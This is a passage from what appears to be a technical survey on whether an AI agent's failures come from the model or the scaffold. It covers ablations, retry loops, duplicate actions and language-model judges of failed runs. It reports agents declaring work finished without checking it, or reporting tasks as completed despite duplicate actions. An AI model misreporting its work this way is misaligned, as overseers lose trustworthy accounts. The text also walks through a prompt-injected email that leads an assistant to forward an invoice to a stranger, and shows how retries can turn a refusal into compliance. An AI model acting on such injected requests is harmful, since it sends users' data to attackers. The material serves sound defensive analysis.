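If removing a component has no effect, the agent may not need it, another component may be doing the same job, or the component may never have been properly connected. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, found disconnected components in an open-source agent system whose documentation lists 25 modules with names such as "causal reasoning" and "theory of mind". They traced the code to see what each module calculates and whether the result affects the system's behavior. In 18 modules, the result never reached any output. Four others produced only decorative text or unused data, and none of the 25 influenced the order in which the system did things.

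Chen and colleagues then recorded 61 predictions and tested them in experiments on 11 of the modules and one module from a second system, confirming 53. The "global workspace" module, for example, gave the same score to 200 different inputs. Another module ran every time but returned the same value for five different settings. Removing either module would have made no difference, so an engineer might have wrongly concluded that the agent didn't need the function the module was named for.

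A planning module shows how misleading that conclusion could be. It solved one of 36 test problems as shipped, and all 36 after the researchers repaired faults in how its parts fitted together. They wrote the problems themselves and tested the planner on its own, so the result doesn't show how much the whole agent would improve. Language models did the initial code tracing, and nobody measured how consistent their verdicts were, although the later experiments contradicted none of them. Before an ablation, an engineer can quickly check whether a component is connected by making it return something absurd. If the context and the scaffold's next step stay the same, it isn't connected.

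An overall score can also hide an effect. In *Beneath the Surface*, all 16 revised agents solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved in eight attempts, but never solved some tasks that the original had. One revised agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 points even though it never solved ten tasks that the original had solved.

It therefore helps to count the specific error that a component should prevent. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) does this for 241 simulated science tasks, using error definitions fixed in advance. Removing the memory raised the number of tasks with the memory error from 14 to 48. Removing a check on the agent's actions raised the number with the corresponding error from 0 to 30, but the first count had to be 0 because the error was defined as an action that the check would block. The outcomes are better evidence, because 16 tasks received the worst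 possible score only when the check was removed, and 12 of those ended at an action it would have blocked.

Any of these differences must also be larger than the difference between two identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran unchanged coding agents and found that swapping the scaffold changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same agent, except in a few pairings of model and scaffold. Ablations also need a baseline from repeated runs. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, averaged four runs per configuration on a travel-planning benchmark and treated differences below 0.035 as noise. The score of one unchanged configuration drifted by as much as 0.05 between nights, so they mostly compared runs from the same night.

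In the ablations, components that gave the agent new abilities, such as a record of its progress and extra tools, accounted for the improvement. The effects of components that enforced rules were mostly within the noise. But the whole revised scaffold raised the two main models' scores by only about 0.14 and 0.09 on the development tasks, so several components that each added 0.03 could account for much of the gain without any one of them being distinguishable from noise.

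### Bundled changes and unequal budgets

Scaffold components use tokens, steps and time. A self-check that adds a model call at every step gives the agent more computation, and any improvement may come from that extra computation. Under a fixed limit on calls, the check leaves fewer for the task. The engineer should therefore set the same limits for the agent with and without the check, and record how much of them each version uses. To test whether the check justifies its extra calls, the engineer can let the agent without it use the same number of calls for something else, such as a second attempt.

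*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one coding scaffold. With the basic setting, the model received the whole conversation at each step, and the run ended when the conversation no longer fitted into the context. The other setting made three changes at once. It shortened old tool results as the context filled up, prompted the model to try something different when work stalled, and corrected or blocked a few predictable mistakes in commands. The table shows how many tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved, with one run per task.

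| Benchmark | Context limit (tokens) | Basic setting | With the three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |

The gains under the tight limits are probably not due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, 34 tasks succeeded only with the changes and 5 only without them, while random variation alone would produce roughly equal numbers.

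The gain disappeared when the context had plenty of room, which suggests that most of it came from shortening the old results. The experiment can't confirm this, because loops of repeated commands also do more harm when space is scarce, so the reminders may also have helped more in that condition. On a third benchmark, FeatureBench, the changes raised the average share of required tests that the agent fixed from 24% to 31% even with ample context. Something besides the saved space may have helped there, although Lewis had to compare an earlier version of the changes with a later version of the basic setting.

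On SWE-bench Verified with the tight limit, the agent also took 6,517 turns with the changes and 3,280 without them, and read 81 million tokens compared with 38 million. Both settings had the same time limit, but without the changes the agent often ran out of context and stopped early. Capping both settings at the same number of turns would remove the benefit being tested, since shortening helps by letting the agent continue. The comparison therefore fairly measures what the package does under these limits, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have done just as well by using the extra tokens in another way, such as starting again with an empty context.

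Lewis proposes a follow-up experiment to isolate the effect of the reminders. Both versions of the scaffold would still shorten results, correct commands and detect stalled work, but only one would send the model the reminder.

### Matching failures to scaffold changes

With dozens of components to choose from, an engineer needs some idea of which to alter first. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, drew on earlier research to match five types of failure with changes that might help:

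| Type of failure | Changes to try |
|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong tool or calling it incorrectly | Clearer descriptions, fewer tools, one simple tool for a common sequence of calls |
| Breaking an instruction | Repeating the key rules, enforcing them in code |
| Lacking knowledge about the task | Adding facts to the prompt or building them into a tool |
| Losing track in a long context | Shorter tool results, summaries, storing material outside the context |
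| Planning badly | Supplying a plan or building it into a tool |

A strong model then read failed runs and revised the scaffold for three small models on seven business tasks. Performance improved significantly in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and task. On a task about approving equipment budgets, Gemma 4 26B's score rose from 75.0% to 98.3%. Its new scaffold had a step-by-step procedure, fewer tools and a rule that blocked sending the same message twice to the same person.

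The result reflects all three changes at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Removing each one separately from the finished scaffold would show that. Yang and colleagues report that 81% of the successful revisions addressed broken instructions and 81% addressed missing knowledge, but they assigned these labels by reading the revisions. The percentages therefore describe what the revisions seem designed to fix, which may not be what caused the improvement.

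The gains also don't show that the old scaffold was at fault, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.3% on the budget task with that scaffold. The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, stayed at 0% on two of the seven tasks through every revision.

*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) has a similar list that starts from the parts of the scaffold. For example, it pairs vague tool error messages with clearer messages as the fix, and outdated memory notes with better retrieval rules. Researchers can use either list to choose which component to test, but they need to run the test to find out whether that component contributed to the failure.

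### An ablation of the email assistant

In the earlier example, the email assistant forwarded an invoice to a stranger in 12% of runs. The company suspects a line in the system prompt ("handle routine requests in incoming mail"), a note in memory ("user approves forwarding invoices") and the forwarding tool. It sends the red team's email 400 times under each of ten conditions. Every condition uses the same model, mailbox, budget and rule that prompts the assistant to look for open tasks. The results below are invented.

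| Condition | Invoices sent in 400 runs | What the company can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No change | 48 | This is the baseline. |
| 2. No change, repeated after all the others | 44 | There was no noticeable drift during the test. |
| 3. Neutral line of equal length replaces the prompt line | 14 | The content of the line contributes to most failures. |
| 4. Paraphrases of the prompt line | 46 | The exact wording makes little difference. |
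| 5. Unrelated note of equal length replaces the memory note | 16 | The content of the note contributes to most failures. |
| 6. Both replacements (3 and 5) | 12 | The line and the note do most of their damage together. |
| 7. Tool description says to forward mail only when the user asks | 40 | There is no clear effect. |
| 8. Mail tool returns the message without the stranger's request | 0 | The failure depends on the request. |
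| 9. Forwarding needs the user's confirmation, which the test user refuses | 0 | Confirmation prevents the harm. |
| 10. Context includes a correct plan: read, summarise, stop | 9 | A plan prevents most failures. |

Conditions 1, 3, 5 and 6 cover every combination of the line and the note. The failure rate is 12% with both, 4% with only the line, 3.5% with only the note and 3% with neither. Removing the line from the full assistant lowers the rate by 8.5 points, but adding it to an assistant with neither raises the rate by only 1 point, which could be chance. The interaction is 7.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 12. A company that started with a minimal assistant and added one component at a time would have judged both the line and the note harmless. The line may encourage the model to act on requests in mail, while the note makes this particular request look approved.

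The zeros in conditions 8 and 9 mean different things. The mail tool had returned the stranger's message accurately, so condition 8 shows how the attack works but does not reveal a fault in the tool. If the logs for condition 9 show that the model still tried to forward the invoice in 47 runs, then confirmation prevented the loss but did not change the model's behaviour.

Eight of the conditions involve a change. At the usual 5% threshold, testing eight harmless changes could produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. The large drops are far too big for that to matter. The drop from 48 to 40 in condition 7 is well within what chance could produce, and the company would need several thousand runs per condition to establish a difference that small.

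Twelve invoices still went out in condition 6, which had neither the line nor the note. The model may follow instructions in mail too readily, or the scaffold may have a fault that none of the conditions changed, such as failing to mark the message as outside text. The company could add the mark and repeat condition 6. It could also run a frozen-context test on one of those 12 runs. If most other models given that context do not send the invoice, the assistant's model is the more likely cause.

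## Retry loops and automatic continuation

The scaffold controls how many attempts the model gets. Most scaffolds let the model try again after an error, and some also prompt it to continue after it has stopped. Under these rules, a mistake the model rarely makes can cause the agent to fail often.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 2% of its attempts at a task, and the scaffold makes it attempt every task 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action per task is

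$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 33\%$$

This assumes that every task is equally risky. If half the tasks carry no risk and the other half carry 4% per attempt, the average is still 2% per attempt, but the chance per task falls to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.96^{20}\right) \approx 28\%$$

For a given average risk per attempt, differences in risk between tasks always lower the rate per task, because extra attempts at a safe task add nothing. After 100 attempts, the rate per task is 87% under the assumption that all tasks carry the same risk and 49% under the assumption that they differ. An engineer who knows only the average rate per attempt can therefore calculate an upper limit for independent attempts, but not the actual rate per task. That limit does not hold if one attempt affects the next. For example, if the risk rises from 2% to 4% after the first attempt, the rate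 per task after 20 attempts is 55%.

The failure rate per attempt depends on the model and its context, while the failure rate per task also depends on the loop. Two companies using the same model could correctly report failure rates of 2% and 33%. The second company could cut its rate to 18% by using a model that fails half as often, or to 6% by keeping its model and allowing only three attempts.

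In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured how repeated attempts affect the success of prompt injection. It tested five malicious tasks, such as sending a login code to a stranger, on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, almost all would have succeeded within 25 attempts. Some attacks must therefore have had very little chance on any attempt. The model is old, but the comparison still shows why a success rate for many attempts should not be calculated from the rate for one.

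In that experiment, the attacker caused the repetition. A scaffold can cause the same repeated exposure by itself if it restarts a failed task from the beginning and the model rereads the same malicious email each time.

### Loops without progress

A loop can also do damage by wasting time. In *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (2026), Armin Catovic of the software company Funnel, writing as armincat, describes how the company randomly assigned each new task in its internal data agent to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM took 7.8 seconds per call and Opus took 18.1, but GLM made an average of 19 tool calls per task, compared with 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer overall. GLM repeated a successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. At GLM's average speed, 254 calls take about 33 minutes.

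In one of those runs, the tool returned a preview of 20 rows, and GLM kept sending the same query to try to get the rest. armincat doesn't explain the other run.

Funnel assigned the models at random, so the extra tool calls are probably an effect of using GLM in this scaffold. But the scaffold also had no safeguard against repeated calls, some tools had ambiguous descriptions, and some saved instructions referred to database tables that didn't exist. Opus got around most of these problems. armincat blames the scaffold more than the model, which makes sense as advice on what to repair but only partly explains the 20-row loop. A model that recognised the preview would have avoided the loop, and GLM might have avoided it too if the tool had labelled the preview clearly. The post doesn't report the number of tasks or any measurements after repairs, so we can't tell how much each fault contributed.

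*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) presents a large set of tasks in which agents operate ordinary software through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. It analyses 2,981 runs by Gemini 3 Flash, including how often the agent got into retry loops, where it repeated actions that had not taken effect. These loops made up an average of 78% of the steps in failed runs and 39% in successful runs.

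A language model assigned these labels by summarising each run without knowing whether it had passed, then matching the summaries to 15 recurring patterns. The patterns overlap, so a step could count as both a retry and a search through menus. The gap doesn't show that retrying caused the failures, because a difficult task would produce more of both. Some agents were also stuck because of obstacles outside their control, such as failed logins and unreachable services, which took up 23% of the steps in failed runs and 4% in successful ones. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently, and they ran Gemini in a scaffold adapted from one written for Qwen.

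### Repeating an action that has already happened

Some actions, such as reading a file, are harmless to repeat, but others, such as sending a payment, have an effect every time. Suppose the expense agent submits a claim and the server doesn't reply in time. The server may never have received the claim, or it may have filed it, with only the reply lost. If the scaffold resubmits the claim without checking, the company may pay twice.

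Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this problem in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models, a minimal scaffold and three production scaffolds. The agents posted announcements, charged customers and started software deployments, while the simulator dropped replies and delayed or duplicated requests. A hidden ledger recorded what actually happened.

When the agent could check whether the first request had worked, the result depended mostly on the model. Leading models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs after losing a reply, because they checked before retrying. Weaker models duplicated an action in 18%. Every task included an instruction to do each action exactly once, and the weaker models did much worse without it.

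Checking before a retry doesn't prevent a duplicate if the first request is still on its way. The agent finds no sign of it and sends it again, and then both arrive. The leading models caused duplicates in 56% of these runs. Li proves that more checking cannot solve this, because until the delayed request arrives, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must at some point resend it, so it will also resend one that is delayed long enough. Waiting works only if someone knows the longest possible delay.

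The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. The service carries out requests with the same key only once. When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

This remedy depends partly on the environment, because a scaffold can attach a key but the service has to honour it. The model may not have made a mistake when a duplicate occurs. In runs where the simulated network delivered a single request twice, the leading models ended up with duplicates 74% of the time. An integrator can't prevent these duplicates with a better model or a lower retry limit.

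Li concludes that the scaffold hardly matters, because the same model behaved almost identically in all four scaffolds tested. That conclusion holds for those four scaffolds. In a separate condition, software between the agent and the services resent failed requests without notifying the model, and the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Such a retry rule is part of the scaffold, so a scaffold that includes one could matter a great deal.

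### Errors left in the context

Most scaffolds leave failed attempts in the context. The model needs some of this material to avoid repeating mistakes, but the material can also mislead it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a simple task to test whether earlier errors reduce a model's later accuracy. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The length of the history stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models were more accurate with a long, correct history, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

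Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A scaffold that kept only the most recent turns also improved Gemma 3's performance, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checks filled the context and introduced new mistakes.

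It is uncertain how much this effect matters for agents doing realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled it, but did not test this by removing the errors from those runs. The effect also depends on what each step requires. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that only had to rise by 1 each turn held up where the running total had failed.

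Pass rates alone can't show that old errors are to blame. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent that succeeds with probability $p_0$ on its first attempt and with a lower probability $p_1$ on every later attempt, because the failed ones remain in its context. Its chance of succeeding within $K$ attempts is

$$P_K = p_0 + (1 - p_0)\left[1 - (1 - p_1)^{K-1}\right]$$

The coding agent Verdent solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent and every task had the same chance of being solved, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's formula matches the actual 81.2% if $p_1$ is 11.3%, which would mean that a failed attempt greatly lowers the chance that the next one succeeds.

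But any formula with one adjustable number can match one result. Verdent's figures also fit an agent that is unharmed by old errors and solves 81.2% of the tasks about 94% of the time and the rest never. Agents that started each attempt afresh show a similar pattern. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks on one attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas five independent attempts would give 86.7%. Yang attributes that gap to differences in task difficulty, which could also explain some or all of Verdent's. The advice that clearing the context is "always beneficial" follows from the model's assumption that failed attempts make later ones worse.

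Direct comparisons of clearing and keeping the context give conflicting results. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 240 fresh runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if the original runs had continued. The researchers restarted only from points where they estimated restarting would be better, so the advantage doesn't apply to failed runs in general. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) gave agents a fresh context under a shared limit of 60 calls. With 20 attempts per condition, the agents failed in different ways but did not succeed more often, and they cost more to run. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) describes earlier work in which continuing beat restarting when both had the same number of tokens. A restart discards what the agent has learned along with its errors, so it probably helps most when the agent has learned little.

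### Prompts to go on after the model has stopped

Automatic continuation is useful because agents often stop too early. When Aggarwal and colleagues used coding agents to set up their software, the agents often declared the work finished without checking it. The researchers had the scaffold respond to every stop by telling the agent to reread its instructions and complete anything it had skipped. They say this fixed many omissions.

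In a more specific form of continuation, a second model examined the screenshots whenever Gemini 3 Flash marked a task as finished, and listed what was missing. The pass rate on 200 long tasks rose from 11.5% to 14.0%, a gain of five tasks that could be due to chance.

A general prompt to continue is riskier than a list of missing items. If the email assistant's scaffold prompts the model to look for open tasks after the summary, the stranger's request for an invoice may be the only one left. The prompt gives the model another chance to follow that request and directs its attention to the malicious text, so the model may be much more likely than usual to make the mistake on this attempt.

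The same rule can turn a refusal into compliance. If a model declines a harmful request 95% of the time and the scaffold retries up to three times, the chance that the model complies at least once is about 19%, assuming independent attempts. That chance would be lower if the model refuses consistently, and could be higher if it treats the continuation prompt as approval from the user. Retrying after mistaken refusals, as Fu and colleagues did in *Incident-Arena*, is reasonable, but a product with the same rule would also retry after correct refusals.

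An engineer can test the continuation prompt by freezing the context at the moment the model stopped and running two sets of calls from it. One set adds the usual continuation prompt, and the other adds a neutral message such as "Confirm that you have finished." If the model proposes the harmful action in 15 of 100 calls with the usual prompt and in 1 of 100 with the neutral one, the wording of the prompt is part of the cause. The engineer should also check whether the scaffold distinguishes between "finished", "stuck" and "declined", because if it doesn't, it will treat a refusal as unfinished work.

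### Measuring what retries repair and what they break

These failures aren't a reason for a company to switch retries off. Even the successful runs in *Gym-Anything* spent 39% of their steps in retry loops. On the long tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate rose from 2.0% with about 50 steps per task to 11.5% with about 1,300. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 3.0% to 27.5% when Aggarwal and colleagues removed a $5 spending cap and raised the step limit from 500 to 2,000.

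The expense agent shows how the benefit and the harm can change as the loop continues. Suppose that 90% of claims are straightforward. On each attempt at one of these, the agent files it correctly 30% of the time, files the wrong amount 2% of the time and otherwise gets an error, after which the scaffold tries again. The other 10% have unreadable receipts. The agent can never file them correctly, but it still files a wrong amount on 2% of attempts. The loop stops as soon as the agent files anything. With these invented rates and independent attempts, the results are:

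| Attempts allowed | Claims filed correctly | Claims filed with a wrong amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 58% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 83% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 84% | 8.9% |

The second and third attempts add 31 points to the success rate and 2.4 points to the harm rate. The last ten add fewer than 2 points to each, because by then the agent cannot complete most of the remaining claims. The model's error rate per attempt stays the same throughout. A limit of three or ten attempts might be sensible, depending on what a wrong payment costs, but a limit of 20 would be hard to justify.

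To make such a table for a real agent, the company can run it once with a high limit and record the attempt on which each success and each harmful action occurred. It can then work out the results for every lower limit without running the agent again, since the third attempt is the same whether or not the scaffold would have allowed a fourth. This doesn't work if the model can see how many attempts remain. If the record shows that the risk rises from one attempt to the next, that would suggest that errors in the context are making later attempts riskier. A constant or falling risk wouldn't rule that out, because the riskiest tasks may have ended early.

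Clearing the context between attempts tests for that harm more directly. Both conditions need the same tasks and total budget, and the engineer should also reset the claims server between attempts. Otherwise the first attempt may leave a half-finished claim that the model no longer remembers, and the second may file a duplicate. In a useful third condition, the scaffold clears the context but keeps a short factual note of what failed. If the agent does better with the note than with either the full history or an empty context, it needs to know what failed but doesn't need the full record of its mistakes.

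For repeated side effects, the engineer can make the test server accept idempotency keys and have the scaffold attach one to each intended action. Duplicates should then fall sharply while the number of retries stays about the same. If wrong payments continue, repetition did not cause them. The engineer has to count duplicates from the server's own records and should include any that the agent later refunded.

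A rule that stops the run after, say, three identical calls with identical results would have ended Funnel's longest loop 251 calls earlier. The rule has to compare results as well as requests, because an agent that checks every minute whether a report is ready may be working correctly. Even then, the report may take longer than three checks, so the scaffold could first tell the model that its results are not changing, and stop the run only if the model keeps making the same call. The engineer should test the rule on tasks the agent normally completes and count how many successful runs it interrupts. The rule will also miss an agent that changes one word of its query each time.

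## Attribution from the record of a failed run

The experiments so far compare failure rates over many new runs, but an investigator often starts with only one failed run and its trace, the step-by-step record of contexts, model outputs, tool calls and results. The investigator can read the trace for signs of where the run went wrong, then test that guess by restarting the run from that point. Finding this step is easier than finding out whether the model or the scaffold caused the failure.

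### Two definitions of the step that failed

Investigators usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

The two definitions can pick different steps. Suppose the expense agent handles a restaurant receipt with a total of €84, and the (invented) trace looks like this:

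1. The model reads the receipt and records €48.
2. The model looks up the company's limit for meals.
3. The scaffold sends the model the receipt again and asks it to check the amount. The model approves €48.
4. The scaffold files the claim, which nobody can withdraw.

If the model had recorded €84 at step 1, the claim would have been right, so step 1 is the decisive error. But the run could still have succeeded after step 1, because the check might have caught the mistake. The run is certain to fail only once the model approves the wrong amount, so Chen and colleagues' definition gives step 3.

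This definition is meant to keep a mistake from counting as decisive while a later component still has the job of catching it. As a result, the blame for one output can depend on the rest of the scaffold. If there were no check or other chance to notice the mistake, step 1 would be the failing step under both definitions.

Each definition has a weakness. A run may have no decisive error if it contains two mistakes that would each have ruined it (a later section covers failures with several causes). And a model draws its outputs at random, so it is rarely true that every continuation fails.

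*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* deals with the second problem by using probabilities. Let $V(h_t)$ be the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history $h_t$ after step $t$, with the steps it has left. The loss at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

On a failed run, these losses add up to the success rate the agent had at the start. The point of no return is the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested. In 47 failed coding runs by Qwen3.6-27B, this point came a median of six steps after the largest single loss. In 30 of the 47, no single loss made up half of the total, so an investigator could not attribute the failure to one step.

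### Language models as judges

Reading a long trace can take an engineer tens of minutes, so researchers have tried to use language models instead. This work began in May 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by systems in which several agents, such as a planner and a web browser, work together. Each run is labeled with the agent and the step at fault. The runs average about 10 model calls in automatically assembled systems and about 29 in a hand-built one.

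Who&When introduced three judging procedures. In the first, the judge reads the whole log at once. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers decisive. In the third, a binary search, it repeatedly chooses the half of the remaining log that it thinks contains the error, until one step is left. With GPT-4o as the judge, the published accuracies were 51% to 54% for identifying the responsible agent but only about 13% for identifying the decisive step.

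Chen and colleagues tried the same procedures on TraceElephant, their own benchmark of 220 failed runs. Its traces are fuller than those in Who&When, which record only what each agent wrote. They added a judge that can look up the inputs and outputs of any step, and a version that can also rerun part of the system. The judge model was again GPT-4o, and they gave it the correct answer or the test results for each task.

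| Procedure | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62% | 28% |
| Step by step | 61% | 17% |
| Binary search | 39% | 13% |
| Looking up steps | 66% | 30% |
| Looking up steps and rerunning | 67% | 33% |

Being able to rerun the system added only six correct steps out of 220, which could be chance. The labels are also uncertain. Three experienced developers first labelled the runs independently, and their labels for the step had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

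Newer models are better at attributing failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five recent models on Who&When. On the short runs, GPT-5.6 Terra found the correct step most often, at 52%. On the long runs, Claude Opus 4.8 found it most often, at 39%, and Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82%. The percentages imply test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs, so the ranking could easily change with other runs.

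Zheng and colleagues also asked whether small models fail at this task because they lack the necessary information. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the failing step. With Qwen 2.5 7B on the short runs, the probe was right 48% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 14% of the time at best. They conclude that the model contains information about the error that doesn't appear in its answers. But only the probe was trained on labelled runs, so some of the gap could come from it learning where in a run this benchmark's errors tend to occur.

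Models trained for attribution have a similar advantage. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained model identified the step with 63% accuracy, compared with 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the agent with 81% accuracy, compared with 54%. The test runs come from a collection that *AgenTracer* (2025) produced by inserting faults into runs and replaying failed runs with changes. A model trained on such runs may do less well on failures that arise naturally.

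Inserted faults do at least give more certain labels. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replayed the beginnings of successful runs exactly and then inserted one error in each replay, producing 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept only errors that turned a success into a failure. The cause is therefore known, but every run in the benchmark has one clear turning point, which most of the 47 coding failures above lacked.

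### AutoTriage and the meaning of kappa

AutoTriage answers a broader question, whether a coding agent failed because of its own limits or because the task was defective. A defective task may have an unclear specification or a test that fails at random. Hu, Shukla and Huang tested nine versions of this judge in *Verifying the Verifiers*, combining three models with three levels of access: only reading text, browsing the files, or running code and tests in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment).

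They measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a person and a judge each blame the agent for 80% of failures and the task for 20%. They would agree on 68% of cases by chance ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), so a kappa of 0.833 would mean they agree on about 95%.

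The best version of AutoTriage, which ran GPT-5.2 Codex in the full sandbox, scored 0.833 on a software engineering benchmark. Agreement between human labellers was 0.929. Running code didn't help every model equally. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* reports that the human study covered 158 cases across two benchmarks.

This agreement is much better than one would expect from the step accuracies above, but the question is easier. "The agent" here means the model and the scaffold together. A company could use AutoTriage to discard failures caused by broken tests, but it would still have to find out which part of its agent caused the rest.

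### Systematic errors in judges

Judges make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Hu and colleagues found that weaker judge models attributed failures to the task too often, because they produced plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the cause.

Stronger models can have the opposite bias. *Executable Prefix Values* mixed ten successful runs in with the failed ones without telling the judges. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of the ten, compared with four for GPT-5.5, three for OpenAI's o3 and one for a human annotator. A successful run can contain real mistakes that the agent later fixes, but a judge that finds a decisive mistake in most successful runs will also find one in a failed run that had some other cause.

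Judges also favour errors that are easy to see. In runs of the multi-agent system Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues' judge identified 52% of the failing steps that occurred in the last third of the run, but 8% of those in the first third. In *Executable Prefix Values*, 31% of the judges' labels fell on edits to the code, but 6% of the largest losses did. The largest loss usually came while the agent was reading files and settling on a wrong diagnosis. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32.

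At 66% of the steps that the four judges labelled, the measured chance of success didn't fall. But each estimate rested on as few as 16 continuations, so the difference between two estimates could have a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, and some of these steps may have done moderate harm. In simulations based on its own measurements, the method also picked the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time.

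Asking the same judge again, or a closely related one, is a poor check on its answer. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer three times in a row for 19 of 20 runs, and the two GPT-6 judges chose the same answer in 52 of 57. They also agreed on the successful runs, where both were probably wrong. A company can learn more about its judge by giving it some successful runs and some runs in which engineers deliberately inserted a fault.

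Counting labels over many runs can introduce another error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined 9,199 runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded. The malicious text had arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of these runs, but 84.6% of the tasks delivered it that way to begin with, so the high percentage is not evidence that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack, they found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

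### Why the failing step does not identify the cause

Even if a judge always found the right step, that would not establish whether the model or the scaffold caused the failure. In the expense example, the model recorded €48 at step 1. Suppose the receipt has two pages, with a subtotal of €48 on the first and the total of €84 on the second. The model may have received both pages and misread them, or the scaffold may have cut off the second page to save space, so that the model never saw the total. A log that contains only outputs would be the same in both cases.

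Stale context can have the same effect. The employee may have uploaded a corrected receipt while the scaffold kept supplying the old one from memory. The model would then have correctly read the receipt it was given and still recorded the wrong amount.

Naming the agent that failed, instead of the step, doesn't help much in deciding whether the model or the scaffold was at fault. The planner, the browser and the checker in a multi-agent system are often the same model, to which the scaffold gives different prompts and tools. If the checker fails, the fault could lie in the model, in the checker's prompt or in what the scaffold gave it to check.

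The way a scaffold labels text can change the model's output. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers moved identical wrong claims from the model's own reasoning into a message from a user, a tool or a memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An investigator who saw only that a model had failed to correct an error might call the model careless, when a different label would have led it to correct the error.

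To settle such cases, the trace has to record what went into each model call as well as what came out. An investigator can then compare neighbouring records:

| Records to compare | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| The raw tool result and the version in the context | Whether the scaffold cut or altered information |
| The age of each memory entry and the current state of the environment | Whether the context was out of date |
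| The full context and the model's raw output | Whether the model erred despite having what it needed |
| The raw output and the call that the scaffold executed | Whether the scaffold misread the model's request |
| The executed call and the final state of the environment | Whether a tool or an outside service failed |
| The reason the run stopped and the limits in force | Whether the scaffold ended the run too early |

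The trace must also include the exact versions of the model and the scaffold, along with settings such as temperature. Chen and colleagues collected much of this with a small program placed between the agent and the model, which logged every request and response without changing the agent. Such a program can't log what a provider adds on its own servers, as OpenAI does for Codex.

When Chen and colleagues hid the inputs from their judge, its accuracy fell from 30% to 19% at identifying the step and from 66% to 56% at identifying the component. Hiding the description of the system as well lowered these figures to 17% and 54%. Chen and colleagues also estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from the outputs alone.

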